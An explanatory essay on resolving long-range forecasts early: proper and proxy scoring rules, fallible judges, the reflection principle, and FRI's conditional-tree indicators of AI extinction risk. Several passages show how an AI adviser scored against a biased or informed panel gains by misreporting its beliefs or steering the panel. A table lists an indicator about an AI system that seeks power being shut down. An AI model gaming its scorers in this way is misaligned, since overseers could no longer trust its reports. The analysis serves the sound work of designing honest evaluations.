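# Resolving long-range forecasts early: proxies, leading indicators and future judges

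## What is lost when a forecast takes decades to resolve?

Long-range forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on events ten or more years away. Foundations, governments and companies depend on it whenever they pay for research or prepare for a disaster. They seldom learn whether their forecasters are good at it, because the answers arrive long after the decisions. Researchers in economics, psychology and, more recently, machine learning have produced a small literature on ways to avoid the wait. It is easiest to see what those methods have to replace by looking at forecasts that resolve quickly.

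### Questions, resolution and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding which answer came true. Resolution means declaring the answer under that rule. The ground truth is the actual answer, even if the declared answer is different.

Good criteria for resolving a forecast take work to write. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on explosive economic growth in the United States. The bet is fair if the probability of such growth is 20%. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year before. The parties named the official data series, ruled out rebounds from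 a recession, and agreed to count only humans in "per capita" in case statisticians start counting AI systems. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the statistics agency's third estimate. If the agency drops the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, so even a question about a published number could depend on a person's judgment.

Judgment tends to play a more prominent part in resolving forecasts over longer spans. The economist Bryan Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that runs to the end of 2044. Under the wording Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if it is plausible, "according to Bryan Caplan", that at least one of several listed economic upheavals took place.

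After resolution, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the answer into a number. The best-known rule comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures.)

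The formula matters because it rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and considers reporting some other number r. The expected Brier score is

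0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

which is smallest at r = 0.7. Reporting 90% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the incentive goes wrong. Under a rule that charges the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the honest 70% costs 0.42 on average and a false claim of certainty only 0.30, so the forecaster does best to exaggerate. Brier had this kind of gaming in mind when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

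His colleagues were trying the score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. They had their answers the same day.

### What delay takes away

Resolving a forecast tests the claim itself, but a long wait can make the forecast impossible to resolve. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little. Many were too vague to judge. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" was. Precise forecasts could also be hard to judge. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15. Nobody in 1967 could have known which population statistics would still be published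 in 2000.

Delay also weakens the incentive to get the answer right, most visibly when money is involved. Suppose two people bet on an event twenty years away, and each gives $100 to a third party to hold until the outcome is known. The winner collects $200. But $100 invested at 5% a year would have grown to $100 × 1.05²⁰, or about $265, so even someone certain of winning would do better to refuse the bet and invest the money.

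The Long Now Foundation runs a registry of long-term bets that eases the problem by investing the stakes. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) summarises the rules. Both sides put up the same amount, and the winner's chosen charity receives both stakes plus half the investment income. If each side stakes $100 and the money earns 5% a year for twenty years, the charity receives about $365. It would get about $265 if the bettor invested $100 on its behalf instead, so the bet is better only for someone at least 73% sure of winning (265 ÷ 365). People who are less confident have no reason to take part, although their opinions may be worth having.

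Discounting also affects prices in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs. At 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in twenty years is worth 38 cents today, so a price of 38 cents on a twenty-year contract might reflect doubt about the event or complete confidence in it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) models a price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks as the time to settlement grows. Its example is a contract on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, that paid out if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 and traded for months at around 96 cents.

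Researchers disagree about how much this distorts real prices. In Gebele and Matthes's data, the average Brier score worsens from 0.032 for contracts within a month of settlement to 0.107 for those more than six months away. Correcting for the discount removes 48% to 88% of the link between horizon and underpricing among near-certain contracts, but it improves the 0.107 score by less than 1%. Most of the gap in accuracy therefore has another cause, probably that later events are harder to predict. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, separated the two effects by simulating a market in which language models traded with the same information at both horizons. Extending the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in real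 trading records. In the simulation, paying traders interest on their open positions, as Polymarket and Kalshi now do, removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

That is encouraging for markets that run for a year or two, but it is weak evidence about twenty-year markets, where a small shortfall between the interest offered and the return elsewhere compounds into a large one. MacAskill, Moll and the others avoided the lock-up by linking the stakes to consumer prices and using no escrow, so a winner in 2034 has to trust the loser to pay.

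Forecasters who work for reputation rather than money face a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that many long-range forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for ever checking their forecasts, and that even for the most prominent exercises, nobody connected with the study seems to have checked them.

Another loss is the track record, the usual reason for trusting one forecaster over another. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as consistently strong relative performance across many questions, because luck matters less when there are many. For example, one forecaster might know that each of a set of independent events has a 70% chance of happening and always say 70%, while another knows nothing and always says 50%, scoring 0.25 every time. The informed forecaster has the worse average score 51% of the time after two questions, 22% after three and about 1% after a hundred.

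A forecaster who makes a fifteen-year forecast at the age of 30, and a new one each time the last resolves, will have two results by 60 and a third at 75. She could make fifty forecasts at once, but they would all resolve when she was 45, and one war or technical breakthrough might decide many of them, so they would amount to far fewer than fifty independent tests. By contrast, the tournaments that made the reputation of "superforecasters", amateurs with unusually accurate records, got through more than 400 questions in four years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the sponsors, a research agency of the US intelligence community, wanted questions that would resolve soon enough to give forecasters rapid feedback. Muehlhauser notes that most of the winning team's forecasts were about events one to six months ahead.

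Forecasters also improve through feedback. A forecaster whose "80%" events happen six times in ten can learn to say 60%, but only after enough of those events have resolved. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work in which forecasters who expected to wait for their results made bolder predictions and relied more on theory. The effect was strongest among people attached to a single big idea.

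Developers of AI forecasters have tried to skip the wait by backtesting, which means restricting a system to information from before some past date and asking it about events since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily later information gets in. Search engines return pages with the wrong dates, and models contain information from after their stated cutoff. Sometimes the fact that a question can already be answered reveals the answer. If a system is asked in a 2025 backtest whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, it can deduce "no" from the year of the test, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed before 2026. For a fifteen-year question, a clean backtest today would need a system whose training data and search results contain nothing from after 2011.

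### Answers that never come

Patience would cure all of this, at least in principle. Some questions stay open however long anyone waits.

Many of these questions are counterfactual. Once a government has imposed a policy, nobody can observe the same country over the same years without it, so a forecast of the policy's effect never resolves the way an election forecast does. Others depend on values. Two people may agree on everything a research programme produced and still disagree about whether it was worth more than the hospital the money could have built, and no later measurement will settle that disagreement.

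Extinction forecasts pose a different problem because, if extinction happens, nobody will be left to use the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2040. In every future where someone can compute a score, extinction hasn't happened, so the best possible forecast was 0%. The Brier score is no longer proper, because a forecaster who cares only about the score should report 0% whatever they believe.

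Caplan gets around this by having the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist can enjoy the winnings. Caplan (2017) gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, $100 in exchange for $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 2030. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a second taker on the same two-for-one terms. The bet is an imprecise measure of belief because it is also a loan. Doubling in thirteen years is about 5.5% a year above inflation, so a person who would have borrowed at that rate anyway should accept even if they have no fear of AI. Someone who can get an ordinary loan at 2% above inflation does better to refuse, however sure they are of doom, because that loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended and would cost about $129 to repay, instead of $200, if it survived. Whether a person takes the bet therefore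 reveals little about their beliefs to someone who doesn't know what other credit they have.

### Advice as a bundle of forecasts

Suppose a foundation has money for one large research programme and asks an AI adviser which to choose. The adviser recommends a search for new antibiotics over a vaccine programme and explains its reasons at length. The programme's value will become clear only in about fifteen years, around 2041. How should the foundation decide whether to believe the adviser?

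A foundation cannot check an adviser's recommendation the way it would check a sum, but it can ask for the forecasts behind it. The adviser might put the chance that deaths from drug-resistant infections fall below a stated figure in 2041 at 30% if the foundation funds antibiotics and 20% if it funds vaccines. The foundation can later score the forecast for the option it chose, but the other forecast cannot be scored because its condition was never met. This works fairly well for small grants with results in six months. After a few hundred decisions, the foundation would know how far to trust the adviser's forecasts, and it could extend some of that trust to those for the options it had turned down.

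Paired forecasts of this kind are flawed even at short range. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster may believe that masks save lives and still predict more deaths under a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad. The difference between the two forecasts then reflects the conditions that lead to a mandate as well as the mandate's effect. They propose asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. This addresses the causal question, but it makes the forecast counterfactual and so impossible to score against events.

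This approach fails when the forecasts take fifteen years to resolve, because they are then as hard to check as the advice was. The foundation will have no scores until 2041, and until then it will struggle to tell a fluent but mistaken recommendation from a sound one. By 2041 it will have spent the money, and its adviser will almost certainly be a different AI system, to which the old one's record may not apply.

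The foundation can still use a substitute for the 2041 answer. It can treat an earlier result, such as whether the programme has a promising compound in animal tests by 2029, as evidence about the distant one. It can ask other forecasters now, and score the adviser by how closely its probabilities match theirs. Or it can have a panel of experts or a more capable AI system review the programme in, say, 2032 and declare how the question should resolve. In each case, an adviser that wants a good score will aim to match the substitute, so it matters a great deal how well the substitute tracks the outcome the foundation cares about.

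## What must a substitute for the real outcome get right?

Suppose the foundation computes its adviser's Brier score in 2032 using a panel's verdict on the programme instead of the true answer. Whether the adviser still gets the best expected score by reporting honestly depends on how that verdict relates to what the adviser believes now.

### Bias and noise

Call the forecaster's belief q, the reported probability p and the substitute outcome Z. Z might be a verdict of 1 or 0, or a probability such as a panel's estimate of 65%. The forecaster doesn't know Z in advance but can form an expectation of it, E[Z], the average of its possible values weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. The variance, Var(Z), is the average squared distance of Z from that expectation. Provided the report has no influence on Z, the expected score is

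E[(p − Z)²] = (p − E[Z])² + Var(Z)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = E[Z]. A forecaster therefore does best by honestly reporting q if and only if E[Z] = q. The true outcome always meets this condition, since someone who gives rain a 70% chance expects the outcome to average 0.7.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues proved this result in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) and called a substitute that meets the condition "unbiased". An unbiased substitute can miss the true probability on every question, as long as the misses cancel out on average.

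A biased panel changes which forecast scores best. If the adviser believes the probability is 30% but expects the panel to give 40% on average, it scores best by reporting 40%. Reporting 30% would worsen its expected score by (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 per question. A forecaster can exploit the bias only if it knows the bias's direction, and Witkowski and colleagues think forecasters may be unlikely to know this in practice.

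Noise, the Var(Z) term, adds the same amount to the expected score of every report, so it doesn't change forecasters' incentives. It does make good forecasters harder to tell from bad ones, but a substitute can be less noisy than the real outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The second scores better whenever the event happens, so on a single question the worse forecaster has a 70% chance of winning. If they were scored against a substitute that always stood at 70%, the first forecaster would always win.

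Witkowski and colleagues found slight evidence of this in data from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that recruited the superforecasters. Their substitute was the crowd's average forecast, moved closer to 0% or 100% because each forecaster holds only part of the available information. An average of 70%, for instance, became 84%. They then tested how often scores on the same questions would identify the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, scoring against true outcomes identified the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the substitute. With four questions or fewer, the substitute did slightly better, presumably because it was less noisy. That it did worse on larger sets suggests that some bias remained, which extra questions cannot average away.

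### A judge who makes mistakes

A judge who answers yes or no can be biased without any favouritism. Imagine one who says yes in 90% of the cases where the true answer is yes and in 20% of those where it is no. A forecaster with belief q expects a yes with probability

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

and should report that number.

| Belief | Best report | Share of the judge's yes verdicts that are correct |
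|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 4% |
| 5% | 23.5% | 19% |
| 30% | 41% | 66% |
| 70% | 69% | 91% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 99% |

The judge's mistakes barely change the best report for a forecaster who believes 70%, but only because this judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel out at a belief of two-thirds. For a forecaster who believes 5%, the best report is 23.5%. It has an expected score of 0.180, against 0.214 for honestly reporting 5% (lower is better).

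When events are rare, nearly all cases are false, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces most of the yes verdicts. Making the judge better at recognising true cases doesn't help. If it caught all of them, the best report for a 5% belief would rise slightly, to 24%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% instead would lower the best report to 6.4%. For a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, the best report with that improved judge would still be 2.1%, about 21 times the belief. A judge of rare events needs a false-alarm rate well below the probability of the event.

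### Correcting for known errors

If the foundation knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the calculation to recover the belief of an adviser who has adjusted its report to suit the judge. A report of 23.5% becomes (0.235 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 5%. But the same calculation would turn an honest adviser's report of 5% into minus 21%.

A better approach is to correct the score, so that the adviser has no reason to adjust anything. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapt a method from machine learning for training on mislabelled data. Let a be the share of true cases that the judge misses and b the share of false cases it passes. Let S₁ be the Brier score the forecast would earn if the event happened, and S₀ the score if it didn't. The corrected score is

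after a yes: [(1 − b) × S₁ − a × S₀] ÷ (1 − a − b)

after a no: [(1 − a) × S₀ − b × S₁] ÷ (1 − a − b)

With the judge above, a forecast of 5% scores 1.031 after a yes and −0.255 after a no, both outside the range of a Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the judge says yes 20% of the time and no 80% of the time, so the forecast's average score is 0.0025, the same as it would have received if scored on the real outcome. The average also matches the true score if the event does happen, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

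The correction makes scores noisier. By Liu and colleagues' variance formula, corrected scores vary about twice as much as true Brier scores for an event with a 70% chance, and almost eight times as much for a 5% event. To learn the same amount about its adviser, the foundation would need to increase the number of questions by roughly the same factor. When a and b add up to 1, the judge says yes equally often whether or not the event happened, the formula divides by zero, and no number of questions will help.

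The correction also assumes that, given the true answer, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to what the forecaster knows. Suppose the adviser has read a flawed drug trial that it expects will mislead the panel. The chance of a false yes on that question is then higher than 20%, and the adviser can gain by predicting the mistake.

### Where the error rates come from

The obvious way to measure a judge's errors is to test it on cases with known answers. AI developers do this when they use one AI system to grade another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then corrects for the errors using the same backward calculation as above, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge had to decide whether items from two reviewers were similar. It correctly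 identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates applied to those pairs, an assumption they call "plausible but untested".

Such assumptions can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. The quantity 1 − a − b is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the harder of Fiedler's two subjects, applying a judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. A foundation that measured its panel's error rates on vaccine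 programmes would run the same risk if it applied them to antibiotics.

Small samples are another problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected percentages came out below zero. The labellers could also see the judge's verdict, which tends to make them agree with it and so makes the judge look more accurate than it is. A judge that never reports a failure is even harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a set of automated transaction agents and reported no failures in one batch. Without separate human checks, nobody could put an upper limit on the true failure rate, because a judge that missed every failure would have given the same report.

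Liu and colleagues show that judges' error rates can be recovered without the true answers, from how often several judges agree. They use other forecasters as the judges, turning each forecast into a random yes or no with the stated probability. Suppose 30% of a large set of similar questions are true and, as before, each judge says yes to 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. One judge then says yes to 41% of the questions, two judges both say yes to 27.1%, and three all say yes to 22.4%. If the judges were guessing at random, two of them would both say yes to only 17% (0.41²). They agree more often than that because they are all responding to the same truth. The three percentages are enough to solve for the three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of true cases.

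The method has one ambiguity, because a world where 70% of the questions are true and the judges say yes to 20% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones would produce the same figures. Someone has to know from another source whether the correct answer is yes for more than half of the questions, which is often easy. *Replication Markets* (2020) reports using the method to score forecasts about scientific claims that nobody would retest.

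The assumption that the judges err independently is much harder to satisfy. Suppose three judges always agree because they all rely on the same misleading early result, and each says yes 41% of the time. Any two of them then both say yes 41% of the time, and so do all three, so the equations give error rates of zero. The method counts whatever the judges have in common as the truth, so it cannot detect a mistake they all share. Shared mistakes are likely among long-range forecasters in 2026, because they have read much the same evidence and none of them knows what researchers will discover in the 2030s.

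### When to adopt someone else's opinion

Philosophers have also asked when a person should adopt the opinion of a later or better-informed judge. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, under which a person who learns that they will later give a claim a probability of r should give it r now. The principle extends naturally to the opinions of other experts. It also implies the condition for an unbiased substitute, which is that the adviser's belief today equals the verdict it expects from the panel on average. If the adviser thinks the panel is equally likely to end up at 20% or 60%, and would adopt either figure on hearing it, then its belief today must be 40%.

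Being better informed in general doesn't make a judge unbiased in this sense. Suppose success and failure seem equally likely at first, and the adviser and the panel each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The adviser's test is positive, so it puts the probability of success at 80%. If the panel never learns of that result, the adviser expects the panel's probability to average only 61%, so its best report is 61%. If the panel sees the adviser's forecast, takes it as honest and adds its own result, it will end up at either 94% or 50%, which the adviser expects to average 80%. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, prove that, in general, a forecaster who reports honestly to a rational judge and is believed expects the judge's final opinion to equal their own on average.

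Showing the panel the forecast creates a new problem, because the adviser's report can then change the answer that the foundation scores it against. Srinivasan and colleagues show that a forecaster gains by pushing the judge towards certainty, since two confident forecasts that agree score better than two hesitant ones. Hiding the forecast removes that incentive but brings back the incentive to move the forecast towards what the panel already thinks. Both problems shrink if the panel has enough independent evidence, because one more forecast then barely changes its view. Alternatively, the foundation can hide the forecast and correct for the bias. In the example, a panel that hasn't seen the forecast averages 68% when the programme will succeed and 32% when it won't, so it behaves like the fallible judge with different error rates.

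The reflection principle has well-known exceptions, all cases where the later opinion comes from something other than learning. One is memory loss: if the adviser knows why an early trial failed and the records will be gone by 2032, the panel's ignorance is no reason for the adviser to doubt what it knows. Another is manipulation. An adviser who expects the programme's staff to charm the panel should predict a favourable verdict without becoming more optimistic about the programme. Changed values are the most difficult exception for a question about worth. By 2032 the panel may care more about commercial returns and less about deaths in poor countries, so it could have every fact right and still answer a different question from the one the foundation asked.

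A subtler problem arises when experts doubt their own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) try to solve it in *Deference Done Better*. If you learn that a panel is the best-informed body there is, you know something the panel itself is unsure of, so you shouldn't simply copy its opinions. A popular fix is to adopt the opinions the panel would hold if it learned this too. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule allows deference to judges who are reliably wrong. For example, a judge might be certain to give success a 20% chance if the programme will succeed and an 80% chance if it will fail. Someone who thinks success and failure equally likely would satisfy the rule with respect to this judge.

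The same judge also shows how a substitute can look unbiased when it isn't. A forecaster who believes the programme has a 50% chance of success expects an average verdict of 50%, and so does best by reporting 50%. But a forecaster who knows that the programme will succeed expects a verdict of 20%, and does best by reporting 20%. The condition E[Z] = q has to hold for well-informed forecasters as well as ignorant ones.

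Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to a judge means preferring to let the judge's probabilities, rather than your own, settle any decision, whatever the stakes. They prove that this amounts to expecting the judge's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. This is a sensible standard for choosing an adviser, but meeting it doesn't make the judge a fair target for scoring. A judge might give success a 90% chance if the programme will succeed and 20% if it will fail. Someone who thinks success is 50% likely should hand the decision to this judge, but they would score best against the judge by reporting 55%.

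Deference can also be limited to particular subjects. *Local Trust*, a blog post on the same theory, gives the example of a weather service that deserves trust about rain but not about stocks. The foundation might likewise trust its panel on infection rates but decide for itself whether the programme was worth the money.

### Three tests

Any substitute for a distant outcome therefore has to face three questions.

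The substitute must be unbiased. The quickest check is to imagine an adviser who is certain that the programme will fail. If the adviser would still expect the panel to say yes one time in five, the panel is biased, most severely for unlikely events. An adviser who is certain of success should expect a yes every time.

The substitute should be independent of the forecast. The foundation should ask whether the panel would have answered differently if the adviser had said something else, and whether the panel and the adviser share sources that could mislead them both. The same concern applies to Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers, and to medical trials that measure tumour size in place of survival, where a treatment may change the measurement without helping the patient.

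Can anyone ever measure the substitute's error? Answers to the other two questions are guesses until someone compares the substitute with the truth. That comparison is impossible for counterfactual questions, and possible but rough for the antibiotics programme. The foundation could give a panel the evidence available in 2017 on programmes that began in 2011, and compare the panel's verdicts with what is known now. If the panel wrongly approved four of twenty programmes that had failed, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Even if the panel were known to approve 90% of good programmes, the best report for an adviser who believed the chance of success was 5% could be anything from 10% to 46%.

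## How are early indicators of a distant outcome found and ranked?

The foundation could do without a panel if some earlier, publicly observable event carried enough information about the outcome in 2041. By 2029, for example, the antibiotics programme may have a promising compound in animal tests, a drug company may have bought the rights to one, or the staff may have published a lot of papers. The foundation needs a way to tell which of these indicators are worth watching. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs studies of forecasters, has developed a measure for this and tried it on a much harder question, whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100.

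### What makes an event informative

An indicator teaches a forecaster something only if its answer is uncertain now and the two possible answers would lead to different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. She thinks a certain indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, and she would raise her forecast to 15% if it did and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. These numbers cohere, because the two later forecasts average out to the present one, as the reflection principle requires:

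0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%

By the same arithmetic, her forecast after a yes cannot exceed 25% (5% ÷ 20%), since catastrophes that follow the indicator can't be more likely than catastrophes of every kind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found that forecasters often broke this rule at first. The researchers programmed their survey to catch the error and ask for a revision.

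An event can be uncertain and still be useless as an early indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a participant, "Eve", who gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack killing or injuring at least a hundred people before 2030. She put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not that happened, so she would learn nothing about that risk from finding out. An event she was certain would happen would also be useless, because her forecast would already account for it.

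### Putting a number on it

Call the current forecast p, the chance of a yes c, and the forecasts after a yes and after a no p₁ and p₀. McCaslin and colleagues define the indicator's value of information as

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D measures how far a new forecast q is from the old one:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The logarithmic scoring rule grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it gives her the best expected score when she reports what she believes. If her belief has changed from p to q, D is the improvement in score she expects under this rule from reporting q instead of p.

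In the example, D is 0.070 after a yes and 0.008 after a no, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.070 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0204. That figure means little by itself, because the most anyone can learn depends on how uncertain they are to begin with. A perfect indicator would reveal the outcome itself, and its value would equal the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

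For a 5% forecast this is 0.1985. FRI's researchers divide the indicator's value of information by this maximum to get its "percentage of maximum" value of information, here 0.0204 ÷ 0.1985 = 10.3%. On average, learning the indicator's answer would remove about a tenth of the forecaster's uncertainty about the catastrophe.

The choice of scoring rule affects the result. Under the Brier score, the same indicator would improve her expected score from 0.0475 to 0.0450, which is only 5.3% of the possible improvement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used logarithms in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

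The foundation could rank its own indicators in this way. Its adviser gave the antibiotics programme a 30% chance of success, and might add these forecasts:

| Indicator, by 2029 | Chance of a yes | Success if yes | Success if no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising compound in animal tests | 40% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Drug company buys the rights to a compound | 5% | 90% | 26.8% | 7% |
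| Staff publish at least 20 papers | 90% | 31% | 21% | 0.4% |

The compound is about sixty times as informative as the papers, and the staff can't produce one by writing more. The sale of rights would be nearly decisive, but it probably won't happen, and we would learn little if it didn't.

A high score doesn't guarantee that an indicator will help with a decision. If the foundation would stop funding only when the chance of success fell below 15%, only the animal tests, of the indicators here, could make it stop. The scores also depend entirely on the adviser's opinions. An adviser that puts too much faith in animal tests will therefore overrate the compound as an indicator.

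### Conditional trees

To find informative indicators systematically, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for events that might happen by a nearer date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The two then repeated these steps for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070. These answers form a conditional tree, a branching diagram of events in which each branch changes the probability of the final outcome.

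The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones. A team of question writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, sometimes adjusting a threshold to make the answer less predictable.

Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers later collected more careful forecasts on 13 of the 75, at around 20 minutes per question. For comparison, they asked the same people about ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites.

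Among questions due to resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular ones (p = .025). For later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

Some of that advantage came from the selection process. The researchers chose several of the 13 questions because they had done well with the same superforecasters in the screening, while people pick questions on public sites for many reasons besides their bearing on extinction. Even with the ninefold advantage, the interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum.

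The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom answered a random selection of the questions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%. Their scores for some of the best indicators were also far apart:

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
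| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction are feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No highly capable AI with good signs of alignment exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

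(An AI is "aligned" if its goals match what its developers or users intend.)

Much of the superforecasters' ranking depends on single opinions. Seven of the eight gave the indicator about banking and voting an average probability of 18% and would hardly have changed their extinction forecasts if it happened. The eighth gave it only 0.5% but would have raised the extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10%, so for that person the indicator was worth 25% of the maximum. It scored so high despite its low probability because half of this forecaster's extinction risk comes from cases where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The other seven scores must average about 0.5%, which would put the indicator well down the list. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that one unusual opinion in such a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. They also report that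 none of the differences between individual questions in either group was statistically significant.

The one-minute screening was also unreliable. It eliminated the question that later scored 6.34%, which the researchers restored for a follow-up survey. For the experts, the second-best question for 2030 was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the screening as a check. Better indicators may well remain among the 62 questions that nobody examined closely.

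The experts' scores suggest that questions that resolve sooner tend to be less informative. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum score, compared with 0.63% for 2030 (p = .043). An indicator that resolves in 2070 provides evidence thirty years before an outcome due in 2100, but it is of little use to anyone who has to decide today.

### Judges inside the indicators

Many of these indicators are resolved by expert opinion. For the question that scored 6.34%, a panel judges whether the world's response to the deaths has noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The pathogen question requires at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that such a pathogen is possible or probably will be within 70 years. The experts' favourite, on whether an aligned AI exists, relies partly on surveys of whether experts think one does. These indicators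 move judgment to an earlier date and a narrower question, although early indicators were supposed to replace it with observation. That may still be an improvement, since a virologist is better placed to judge a pathogen than the fate of humanity. But the panel's false alarms will distort forecasts of the indicator just as they would forecasts of the outcome.

The scores also depend on judgment, because they record how far a few forecasters think they would change their minds. Nobody has measured how informative these indicators are about extinction, since that would require many cases in which the answers to both the indicator question and the long-range question were known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions resolve. This would show whether they change their minds as they predicted, but not whether those changes are justified.

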